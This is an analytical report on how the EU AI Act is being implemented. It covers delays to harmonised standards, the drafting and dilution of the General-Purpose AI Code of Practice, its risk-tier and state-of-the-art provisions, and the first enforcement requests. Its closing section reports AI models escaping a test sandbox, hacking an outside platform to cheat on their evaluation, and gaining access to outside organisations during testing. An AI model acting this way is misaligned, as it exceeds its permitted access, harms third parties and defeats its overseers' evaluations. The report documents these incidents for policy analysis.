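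| prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5 | Accuracy; robustness | Projects begun on 4 August 2026 |

The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard sets requirements for how a provider sets up, runs and maintains a quality management system. Work on it started more than a year late because of the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, but it still finished first. This may be because the committee could borrow from an international text. It also seems easier to agree on how a company should manage its work than on how often its product may be wrong.

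The remaining timetable is tight. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard, about six months before the new deadline. The Commission took three months to cite EN 18286. If it takes as long to cite the logging standard, a provider might have only about three months to rely on it before the duty applies. The standards on accuracy and robustness are further behind.

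### Rights, and the Commission's fallback

Harmonised standards traditionally dealt with matters such as whether a toy burns or what chemicals it contains. The AI Act is the first law to use them to show respect for fundamental rights, according to the researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, whom Corporate Europe Observatory cites. Critics object that an engineering committee should not decide how much discrimination is tolerable. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, argues in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards must remain technical tools and must not regulate workers' rights.

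The Commission answers that it reviews every standard, and that Parliament and the member states can object. But under its checklist for the review, a standard should avoid interpreting the legal requirements and also be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard for a toy's flammability can do both, but the two conflict when the law requires "appropriate" accuracy, because a committee that names an acceptable error rate has interpreted the law, and one that doesn't has left the choice to the provider. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies' tendency to focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, so in the example of the job applicants, the company selling the program might be the only one to judge whether a 23% error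 rate is acceptable.

Legislators foresaw that standards might fail. Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, as a legal act, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline, ignore its terms or don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. Following the specifications would give a provider the same presumption of conformity as following the standards. A provider that used another method would have to justify it as at least equivalent. The Commission could then set a maximum error rate for hiring software and be publicly accountable for it, though it would need its own experts to choose the right rate.

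The Commission can adopt common specifications only if it has cited no standard for the requirement and expects to cite none within a reasonable time, and "reasonable" is another vague term. In February 2026 the Commission said that it wasn't planning common specifications. It said it might instead issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The August 2026 deadline has since passed without standards on accuracy or robustness, so one of the conditions for adopting common specifications appears to be met, though the postponement has made doing so less urgent.

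## Drafting the EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems because the standards were late, but it let the duties on general-purpose models apply on time, from 2 August 2025. No harmonised standard covered these models, and the Commission hadn't requested one. Instead, providers had the Code, published about three weeks before the duties began. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, each company decided whether to sign it, and the AI Office and the member states' representatives decided whether it was adequate.

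### A late compromise

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council and the Parliament each added some. The Council wanted to extend the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, once the Commission had adopted a further legal act. The Parliament preferred that the AI Act itself set specific duties for "foundation models", as general-purpose models were usually called at the time. It also wanted the AI Office to hold a regular dialogue with developers, partly about "industry best practices for self-governance".

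In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a "non-paper", an informal negotiating document, in which they opposed subjecting foundation models to "un-tested norms". They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which European standards could supplement later. "Mandatory self-regulation" describes the eventual law fairly well, because a provider can choose not to sign the Code but must still meet the duties that the Code explains.

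The closing negotiations were private, so the link between the non-paper and the Act's codes of practice is inferred from timing and wording. Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the drafting of the Code's copyright rules, draws this inference in his account of the process, and it's hard to think of a better explanation. His role makes the account well informed but not impartial. Outsiders can't easily check it against the other chairs' recollections, because all the chairs had to sign a confidentiality declaration that lasts until 10 July 2030.

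### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

Article 56 of the AI Act, which governs codes of practice for general-purpose AI models, lists the subjects a code should cover and the groups that may take part, but doesn't specify who should write it. The AI Office appointed 13 unpaid chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence. Most had a background in computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. A majority worked outside the EU, at universities such as Stanford, Oxford and Montréal.

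In the committee that writes the EU's AI standards, sustained opposition from one important group can hold up a text. The chairs of the Code faced no such rule and could adopt wording that most participants rejected, which according to Peukert they sometimes did. Peukert knows of no other EU instrument below the level of legislation that independent experts have drafted in a similar way.

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and opened a consultation that drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting at the end of September. The chairs published the first draft on 14 November, gave participants two weeks to comment, and received 354 responses. The second draft came out on 19 December, three weeks after comments closed, so the chairs had to review about 17 responses a day while rewriting the text. The new draft was 66 pages long, up from 36, and comments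 were due by 15 January. A company with a policy team in Brussels could review and comment on it over Christmas much more easily than a charity with two employees.

The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, after another 336 responses. The chairs missed the Act's deadline of 2 May and finished on 10 July.

One large change concerned measurement. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* proposed "key performance indicators" for many of its commitments. One indicator would have required companies to give outside evaluators access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. Another was whether a company's safety framework, its document on how it will assess and limit severe risks, was "comparable in rigor, breadth, and depth" to those of similar providers.

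The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all the indicators. The chairs told participants not to expect them back and said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Some indicators were worth keeping, because an inspector can easily check whether a company met a 30-day deadline. Comparing a company's framework with its competitors' was a worse idea, because it would have turned a compliance convention into an official test. If every company's framework had been weak, they would all have passed.

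The AI Office delegated the drafting of the voluntary Code to the chairs but wrote the template for summarising training data itself, although Article 56 names that summary as a subject for a code. Every provider must fill in the template, whether or not it has signed the Code. Participants saw the AI Office's preliminary ideas for the template once and could comment in writing. In a box inserted into the Code's second draft, the AI Office also warned that the list of systemic risks "might ultimately be better placed in related AI Office guidelines", because "systemic risk" had to mean the same for companies that didn't sign.

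### How discrimination left the required list

Two provisions show how the bargaining affected the text. One required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, and the other required outside experts to evaluate models before release.

| Text | Large-scale discrimination | Outside evaluation before release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Required | "Sufficient independent expert testing" |
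| Second draft, December 2024 | Required, but excluding intentional misuse | Required for some risks, if the provider can find an assessor |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" |
| Final text, July 2025 | Signatories must consider it, but may conclude that it isn't systemic | Required, with two exemptions |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) named six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic. Five of them involved cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, automated AI research, and manipulation. The sixth was "Large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies".

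In the second draft, the chairs kept discrimination on the required list but described it more narrowly, as "Risks from model propensities causing large-scale illegal discrimination". Their example was a model used widely in high-stakes automated decisions. If many employers bought hiring software built on one biased model, for instance, they could all reject the same applicants. Signatories committed only to considering every risk on a second list, headed "Additional risks for consideration".

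In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to the weaker list, which they renamed "Other types of risks for potential consideration". Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* describes this as a change from "additional" to "optional". Companies had to define levels of severity for each risk on the required list, including a level they considered unacceptable. They could choose whether to do so for risks on the weaker list.

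The chairs gave two reasons, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, disputes both in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The first was that other laws dealt with these risks better. CDT replied that most of the AI Act's protections against discrimination bind the makers of AI systems, who can do little about bias in the underlying model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms, requires no assessment of fundamental rights. A developer could fall outside all of these laws and still supply a biased model to thousands of businesses.

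The other reason was legal. The chairs included a risk only if it was specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A much simpler program can also discriminate, so on this reading discrimination doesn't qualify. CDT called the reading too narrow because the Act also links systemic risk to a model's reach. It cited research in which larger models processed African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers, which suggests that this kind of discrimination can increase with capability.

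The chairs' reading had some basis in the law, since the Act's definition of systemic risk does refer to high-impact capabilities. But they had listed the same criterion in the second draft and still kept discrimination on the required list. The definition didn't change between December and March, so something else must have persuaded them to apply it more strictly. Tech Policy Press reports that an unnamed person at a civil society workshop justified asking less of AI companies as a way to keep Europe from falling behind in AI innovation. That is a single remark, but it fits the change better than the legal argument does.

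Most published criticism of the Code addresses this third draft. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, replaced the draft's two lists with two procedures. Signatories must always assess four "specified systemic risks": weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also list other risks that could be systemic, analyse them, and decide which ones are. This second procedure must cover risks to fundamental rights, and the appendix gives non-discrimination as an example.

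A signatory therefore can't skip discrimination, as it could have under the third draft. But it can study the subject briefly, conclude that the risk isn't systemic for its model, and stop there. The AI Office can question that conclusion, so the requirement is stronger than the third draft's. It's still much weaker than the first draft's, because there the chairs had decided for all signatories that discrimination was a systemic risk.

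### How outside evaluation survived

In the first draft, signatories promised "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or suitable third parties. The chairs asked participants when such assessment might be "counterproductive or unnecessary". Providers replied that there were still few qualified evaluators, that the work could be onerous, and that compulsory assessment could become a system of official approval before release. Other participants wanted stricter requirements than the chairs had proposed.

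In the second draft, the chairs gave providers much of what they wanted. A company would need outside assessors only for risks that it lacked the expertise to assess itself, or where it couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. If it couldn't find a qualified assessor after a "good faith effort", it could use its own staff and explain why. It could still reject the assessors' recommendations if it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office. To address the worry about official approval, the chairs made this report due by the time of release and only encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier.

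When a new model is judged against those already on the market, one company's mistake can become the standard for another. Suppose a company releases a model that gives novices dangerous help with biology, and its tests fail to reveal this. A second company could then skip outside assessment for that risk by showing that its own model is no worse.

In the third draft, the chairs made outside assessment the default again. Signatories would obtain "independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", unless the model could be "deemed sufficiently safe". CDT welcomed this but noted that assessors were required to examine only the risks the company had identified, and did not have to look for any it had omitted. If a company left out discrimination, its assessors could thoroughly test whether the model helped with weapons and never check whether it treated people equally.

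The final text puts the requirement in an appendix on model evaluations, where it still binds signatories. They must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable model or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The chairs also narrowed the outside assessor's task somewhat, from judging the risk as a whole in the third draft to testing the model in the final text.

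Providers obtained exemptions and a narrower task, but they didn't get the voluntary arrangement that some participants had requested. Discrimination lost its place on the required list and never regained it. Steady dilution under industry pressure would explain the change to the list, but not why providers failed to get a voluntary arrangement. The drafters' backgrounds may have mattered, since many of them knew AI model testing well and few knew discrimination law well, though this is conjecture.

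### The dispute over access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, accused the AI Office of giving large developers privileged access to the drafting. Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati made a similar charge. The critics objected to separate workshops for providers, matching wording from Google and Microsoft, and the involvement of consultants with industry ties.

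Nobody disputes that providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, which ran throughout the process. According to Peukert, everyone else could speak to the chairs live only in four plenary meetings, where few people got to speak. If those meetings had offered eight hours of open discussion in total, each of the 1,000 participants would have had less than half a minute. Chairs could also meet privately with anyone who asked, but that helped mainly those who knew whom to ask and had the time. By the time the third draft was out, the main structure of the Code was in place. The chairs then planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on others' models, according to the European Commission.

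The matching wording is weaker evidence. It suggests that the two companies coordinated or drew on the same source, which is ordinary lobbying (civil society groups also signed joint letters), but it doesn't show that the chairs accepted what the companies asked for. The explanatory notes in the second draft are more useful because they state which objections led to which changes. The chairs attribute the later deadline for the report to providers' concerns. They also removed a rule requiring the report to match what the company had used for its internal decision, after some respondents warned that lawyers might then insist on approving research into risks before staff could begin it. That objection was sensible, but accepting it meant that the AI Office might see a more polished document than the company's managers had seen.

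The best legal defence of the workshops is Article 56(3), which allows the AI Office to invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of codes, whereas civil society, academics and other experts "may support the process". Peukert adds that only providers have to meet the duties and can sign the Code, and that they know the technology best. These are good reasons to consult companies closely, but they don't explain why the people whom the Act protects had so much less time with the drafters. Article 56(3) also places "independent experts" among those who merely support the process, so the chairs, who were independent experts, had a far larger role than the Act describes.

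The final text also suggests that companies' access didn't let them dictate the result. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter's minimum standard "goes far beyond current industry practices". If so, the chairs did more than write down what companies already did. But a text can exceed existing practice and still be weaker than it would have been with equal time for everyone. The third draft's treatment of discrimination looks like an example.

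### What each side could refuse

Companies could refuse to sign the Code. A single company that refused would have to demonstrate compliance another way and could expect more questions from the AI Office, but the Code would survive without it. If most large developers had refused, the chairs would have produced a document that hardly anyone used, and the AI Office would have had to examine a different method of compliance for each company.

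The Commission could also threaten to impose binding rules itself. If the chairs failed to finish a code, or the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could lay down "common rules" in an implementing act, which it adopts under the supervision of a committee of member states. Peukert compares this power to a sword of Damocles, because the Commission's rules might have been much more burdensome than anything companies would sign.

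The threat had weaknesses. The committee would have included France, Germany and Italy, the governments that had originally asked for self-regulation. The Commission also has a similar power to write specifications for high-risk systems, but it chose to postpone the law rather than use that power. But each draft of the code made the threat easier to carry out, because the Commission could have adapted the text if the companies had rejected it, instead of starting from nothing. The chairs' third draft contained a 61-page safety section.

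Timing probably favoured the companies. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year after the duties did, so a company that refused to sign risked little in that first year. But the AI Office needed a usable text before the duties began.

The chairs could write what they liked but had no power to give it legal effect, so they had to guess what companies would sign and what the AI Office would accept. Peukert believes the final text reflected the "red lines" of all the key actors, since signing and approval took only three weeks. This seems right for the companies that signed. It also means the decisive bargaining took place before 10 July, in conversations that the chairs can't describe without the AI Office's permission.

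Civil society groups had no comparable leverage, because the Code could take effect without their agreement. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), some of them warned that the third draft would make the Code unfit as a model for a later standard. The chairs described the Code as a possible "bridge" to a harmonised standard, so an omission in the Code could carry over into that standard. The Commission still hadn't requested such a standard when Peukert wrote, after the Code had taken effect.

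The groups' most promising route was through the European Parliament. Article 56 gives the Parliament no role, but the chairs consulted its members in every round. The joint letter cites a news report from March 2025 that EU legislators had raised "great concern" about the draft. In July, leading members described the final version as a compromise that "retains core protections" despite "intense lobbying". The legislators' earlier objections may have helped to bring fundamental rights back into the required procedure. The timing is consistent with this, but the public record doesn't show what persuaded the chairs.

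### Who signed, and how the Code took effect

Twenty-six companies signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and smaller European developers such as Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta's duties under the Act stayed the same, but its refusal showed that the Code could survive without one of the largest developers.

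xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission accepted this and said xAI would have to show in other ways that it met its duties on transparency and copyright. It is unclear whether the Act allows such a choice. Article 56(7) lets providers of less advanced models sign up only to the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, which is roughly the reverse of what xAI did. But the chairs had published the final text as three separately authored chapters, which made partial signing easier to defend. Peukert doubts a court will ever settle the question, because the companies benefit from the choice and have no reason to challenge it.

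How the Code would gain legal effect was also unclear until the last moment. Article 56(6) describes two procedures. In the first, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether a code adequately covers the duties. In the second, the Commission may "approve" a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Under another provision, companies can rely only on an "approved" code, which seems to require the second procedure. The Commission suggested the same in its published answers to common questions.

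Eight days after the Code came out, the Commission said in its guidelines that a positive assessment by the AI Office and the Board would be enough. Both published their assessments on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties applied. Peukert defends this solution by pointing out that EU data protection law also separates approval of a code from a later decision to give it general validity. The argument is reasonable, but companies were deciding whether to sign while the Commission was still explaining how their signatures would come to count.

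Peukert thinks that giving the Code general validity through an implementing act would have ruled out other ways of demonstrating compliance, even for companies that hadn't signed it. On that reading, Meta would have had to follow the Code. The Commission instead used the simpler procedure, which kept the Code voluntary and avoided a vote in the committee of member states.

### Who was responsible for the result

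Peukert concludes that responsibility for the Code is hard to assign because the chairs controlled the drafting, the companies the signing, and the AI Office and the Board the approval. None of them held a formal vote on the text. If the Code's treatment of discrimination turns out to be a mistake, the chairs can say they needed signatures, the companies can say they didn't write the text, and the AI Office can say independent experts wrote it.

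This describes the formal powers accurately but understates the influence of the AI Office, which was involved at every stage. The AI Office chose the chairs, designed the process, gave legal advice on the drafts, invited companies to sign, and then helped to judge whether the result was adequate. It also supervises the companies that use the Code. If one body has to answer for the Code, the AI Office is the obvious candidate, although it couldn't compel anyone to sign, and Peukert reports that the chairs didn't always draft in a way that the Commission welcomed.

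The Nuclear Energy Institute wrote the American nuclear industry's guide and the regulator edited it, whereas AI companies commented on a draft of the Code by people they hadn't chosen. But an American plant that rejected the industry's guide needed the regulator's approval for an alternative. An AI company that rejects the Code has to justify its own method to the AI Office, but it doesn't need approval before releasing a model.

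Companies will also have a say in future versions. The AI Office has to review the Code regularly, with a new round expected at least every two years, and can encourage updates as the technology changes, but it can't impose them on existing signatories. In the preamble to the third draft, the chairs noted that signatories would have to sign any update, so a company can decline a version it finds too strict.

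## How the EU code has been read and enforced since it was signed

A company that has signed the Code can refuse later changes to its wording, but the standard set by a word like "appropriate" can become stricter or looser without any such change. Since the summer of 2025, the Commission, the signatories and their lawyers have been working out what such words require.

### What following the Code proves

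Following the Code helps a provider demonstrate that it complies with the AI Act, but Samwald and colleagues state in the chapter on safety and security that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Following a harmonised standard would protect a provider better, because it carries a presumption of conformity.

In its answers to common questions about signing, the European Commission says that it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, and that they benefit from "increased trust". It also said it would treat new signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to implement every measure. Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. This probably means a lower fine, though the Act specifies no discount. The commitments might also count against a company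 that broke them.

The Commission suggests that providers that don't sign carry out a "gap analysis" comparing their own measures with the Code's. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Even for Meta, the easiest way to demonstrate compliance may therefore be to go through the Code measure by measure and explain how its own measures differ.

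Some advisers already describe the Code as more than just one way to comply with the Act. The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act does not require compliance with those chapters. Mätzler's firm represents providers of these models in the EU, so its clients may well treat the Code as the standard whether or not they sign it.

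The Commission could use an implementing act to give the Code "general validity" throughout the EU, but it's unclear what that would do. Peukert thinks it would bind even providers that hadn't signed. On a weaker reading, providers could rely on the Code in every member state, as with codes of conduct in EU data protection law, which cover only the organisations that join them. The Act's wording favours the weaker reading, because Article 55(2) lets providers comply by other means and an implementing act can't remove an option that the Act itself grants. But the AI Office already supervises these models for the whole EU, so on that reading general validity would add very little.

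### What Measure 4.1 leaves to the company

Measure 4.1 of the safety chapter requires signatories to "describe and justify" how they will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. For the four risks that the Code names, which include cyberattacks and loss of control, they must define measurable and "appropriate" tiers of risk, based mainly on what the model can do. At least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. Signatories must also explain how they will use the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and apply them with an "appropriate" safety margin.

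Suppose a company decides that a model reaches a dangerous tier when it correctly answers half of a set of hard virology questions. Its new model scores 46%. A five-point safety margin would raise that to 51%, and the company would have to treat the model as having reached the tier, but a three-point margin would raise it only to 49%. A competent expert could defend either margin. The company chose the margin, as well as the questions, the 50% threshold and the safeguards that the tier triggers.

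The code does limit these choices somewhat. The margin has to allow for tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, for improvements after the assessment, and for users who get around the safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, a company may go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as holding the model back or adding safeguards, then assess the risks again. It also has to give the AI Office a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

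A company that set an absurdly high tier would therefore have to defend it in writing. But the report containing that defence is not due until the model goes on the market, and a company acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days later. Nobody outside the company has to agree with its tiers before release, whereas an aircraft manufacturer needs the FAA to accept its judgement of how serious a failure would be.

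The Code is much more exact on other subjects. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. They must design their security against, among others, attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The Code gives no similar figure for acceptable risk, probably because nobody knew what it should be. Samwald and colleagues describe finding the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge", and a number chosen in 2025 might have become outdated. But without a number, the most important judgement, how much risk is acceptable, is left to the companies.

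### A standard that depends on competitors

Some of the code's requirements depend partly on what other companies do. A signatory's safety framework, model evaluations and methods for estimating risk must be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what providers of models with systemic risk accept, at the time, as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks.

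Suppose three companies test whether their models could help a novice make a biological weapon. Two use written questions. The third recruits novices and measures whether the model helps them with harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. Written questions are best practice if the industry regards them as good enough. The laboratory trial goes beyond best practice, so the AI Office could tell the other two that their evaluations fall short.

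This would be close to Learned Hand's reasoning about the tugs, and the opposite of HSE's policy towards employers who exceed accepted practice. An industry should also find it harder to keep the Code's standard low than one based on ordinary custom, because the forefront includes research. A university that publishes a better test can raise the standard even if no company adopts the test.

The definition can also lower the standard that companies must meet. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced models, and best practice depends on what they accept. If the third company stopped its laboratory trials because of the cost and had never published the method, the other two would have little to live up to. Under recital (f), an alternative that achieves equal safety more efficiently should count as advancing the state of the art, which gives cheaper methods some encouragement. This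 is reasonable where people can measure safety, but a company may find it easier to show that a method is cheaper than to show that it is equally safe.

The drafters also applied the term "state of the art" unevenly. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", while Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are "appropriate", which the glossary allows a company to achieve through best practice alone. On the face of it, the code sets a higher standard for measuring a risk than for reducing it. Recital (a) narrows this gap by stating that appropriate measures will "often" have to be at least state of the art, unless something less advanced can conclusively rule out the risk.

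The definition seems more likely to raise standards for testing than for decisions about release. Researchers publish tests, so the AI Office can point to a better one. The forefront in deciding when not to release a model is much harder to identify, because a company that holds one back may say nothing about it.

Another provision lets companies use older models as a baseline. A model on the market before the Code was published can serve as a "safe reference model" without having gone through the Code's risk assessment, provided the company knows enough about the model and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If a new model is similarly safe, the company can skip outside evaluation. This mostly helps with minor releases, because the new model must score no higher than the old one on the relevant benchmarks, apart from increases too small to affect the risk.

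### Guidance after signature

Recital (i) of the safety chapter lets the AI Office influence what signatories have promised without amending the Code. In it, signatories recognise that they must interpret the chapter "in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". The word "any" seems to include guidance written after they signed. If the AI Office announced that a margin below five points was rarely appropriate, the company in the virology example would have to take that into account.

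This power has limits. Guidance can explain the Code's words but can't easily contradict them, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. A company that dislikes the guidance can withdraw from the Code at any time, but it then loses the benefits of signing and still has to satisfy the same regulator.

Under the recital, signatories should also read every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company that followed a procedure exactly while knowing that it didn't work would be misreading the Code. The Code's text therefore gives the AI Office a reason to ask whether a procedure works, a question that many judges skipped in the American employment cases.

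The European Commission had already begun to add its own interpretation. On 18 July 2025 it published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They address the scope of providers' duties under the Act, which is a separate question from how much risk a provider may accept.

The Signatory Taskforce, founded on 30 January 2026, is a more continuous source of interpretation. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories established it to apply the Code coherently, and the AI Office chairs it under published rules of procedure. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not signatories. By September 2026 the Commission's list of companies that had signed the whole Code had fallen from 26 to 21, but it still included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Evaluators and civil society groups can't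 sign the Code, so they have no seat on the Taskforce as signatories.

At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how data on the use of released models could help companies assess risk. It also reviewed companies' duty to tell copyright holders about the programs they use to collect training data from websites. The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses in safety frameworks, in which a company reserves the right to change its approach to safety if a competitor releases a capable but potentially unsafe model. The usual argument for these clauses is that a second such model adds little danger once the competitor's is available.

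The AI Office told signatories that such clauses were only for exceptional circumstances and needed appropriate safeguards, according to two CADE accounts of the same meeting, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* and *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. So the regulator accepted the practice in principle and tried to limit it. But "exceptional" and "appropriate" are again open to interpretation. If one company releases a risky model and two others cite it to justify doing the same, each of the two could call its circumstances exceptional, even though the three together would have changed what is normal. It's also unclear whether remarks at a meeting count as "guidance" under recital (i).

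### From Article 55 to an organisation chart

The Code's provisions on responsibility for risk show how much detail it can add to a short legal text. Article 55(1) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but doesn't specify who inside the company should do it. Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to define clear responsibilities, provide adequate resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". Measure 8.1 divides responsibility into four parts.

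| Responsibility | What it involves | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks from models day to day | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with the work and checking it | An executive who doesn't run research or products |
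| Assurance | Telling the board whether the system is adequate | For example, the head of internal audit |

A company that follows all of these arrangements, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. This is rather odd, since following the Code as a whole creates no presumption that the company complies with the Act. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements.

On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a further interpretation of Measure 8.1, which was already one of the more detailed parts of the Code. The report concentrates on this measure because, according to its abstract, "the need for clarification is greatest here". It interprets the text much as a lawyer would interpret a statute, by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose. It also notes how the measures reflect best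 practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns both analyses into priorities and a detailed checklist.

The company's own safety framework is at the bottom of this chain, and it must describe how the company has allocated the responsibilities. A developer would lose the presumption if, for example, its only executive responsible for support and monitoring also led a team that trains new models, because that executive would be checking risks they help to create. The developer may still argue that its responsibilities are clear, but it would have to make that argument to a regulator whose parent directorate has published a checklist.

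The checklist consists of recommendations, so departing from it isn't automatically a breach of the Code, let alone of the Act. Companies will probably use it anyway, because a compliance officer can go through it in an afternoon, whereas working out what "clear" responsibility means could take weeks and produce a less certain answer. Once several companies have adopted the same organisation chart, a different one may start to look wrong.

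None of this shows that the executive in charge of checking risk can stop a release. Employers in Edelman's research appointed equal opportunity officers who had no real authority. The Code seems to anticipate this problem. Measure 8.2 requires companies to give the people responsible appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The signs of a healthy culture suggested in Measure 8.3 include anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns, and internal reports that lead to action. These are better evidence than job titles, though the company normally runs the survey.

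### The first requests for information

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate models and order corrective measures, under the articles listed in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Before that date, supervision had been "very cooperative", according to Mätzler.

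On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers of the most advanced models prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request, and then a fine if it ignores that one too.

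These subjects closely match the Code. Its sixth commitment covers theft, for instance, and an appendix covers outside evaluators. The AI Office seems to be using the Code as a guide to what the Act requires, which is sensible because Article 55 is short. Virkkunen's description includes no questions about where companies set their risk tiers or whether their safety margins are large enough.

The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. It chose those that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered earlier informal questions. It didn't write to every provider about safety because, Virkkunen explained, it had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. Informal conversations save work and may get franker answers than a legal demand. But if the AI Office has accepted a company's approach this way, outsiders can't tell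 what it accepted or why.

Staffing limits what the AI Office can examine. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit responsible for enforcement. Three days later, McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. These may be largely the same people, since Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a *New York Times* report from late September that put the AI safety unit at about 40. By comparison, two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power site would total about 120 people. The AI Office has far fewer companies to watch, but their products change much faster than reactors do.

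Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the number of officials to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The article predicts that enforcement will meanwhile depend on complaints instead of systematic checks. The Commission has opened channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on others' models, and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers would be especially useful to a small team, because an employee may know that the company doesn't follow the procedure in its framework.

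### Models that escape from testing

The hardest dispute so far is whether the Act applied at all. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, reached the internet through a flaw in another company's software, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Stan, they did this to cheat on their own evaluation. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing.

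The EU was investigating both companies by October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), says the AI Office sent them requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. These may have been among the August requests, since Virkkunen again named security, outside evaluation and monitoring as the subjects. Both companies had signed the Code, which evidently didn't spare them formal questions.

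The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing, and that it would be a stretch to say an agent has been put into service because it escaped. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, answered that the AI Office won't enforce the rules in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

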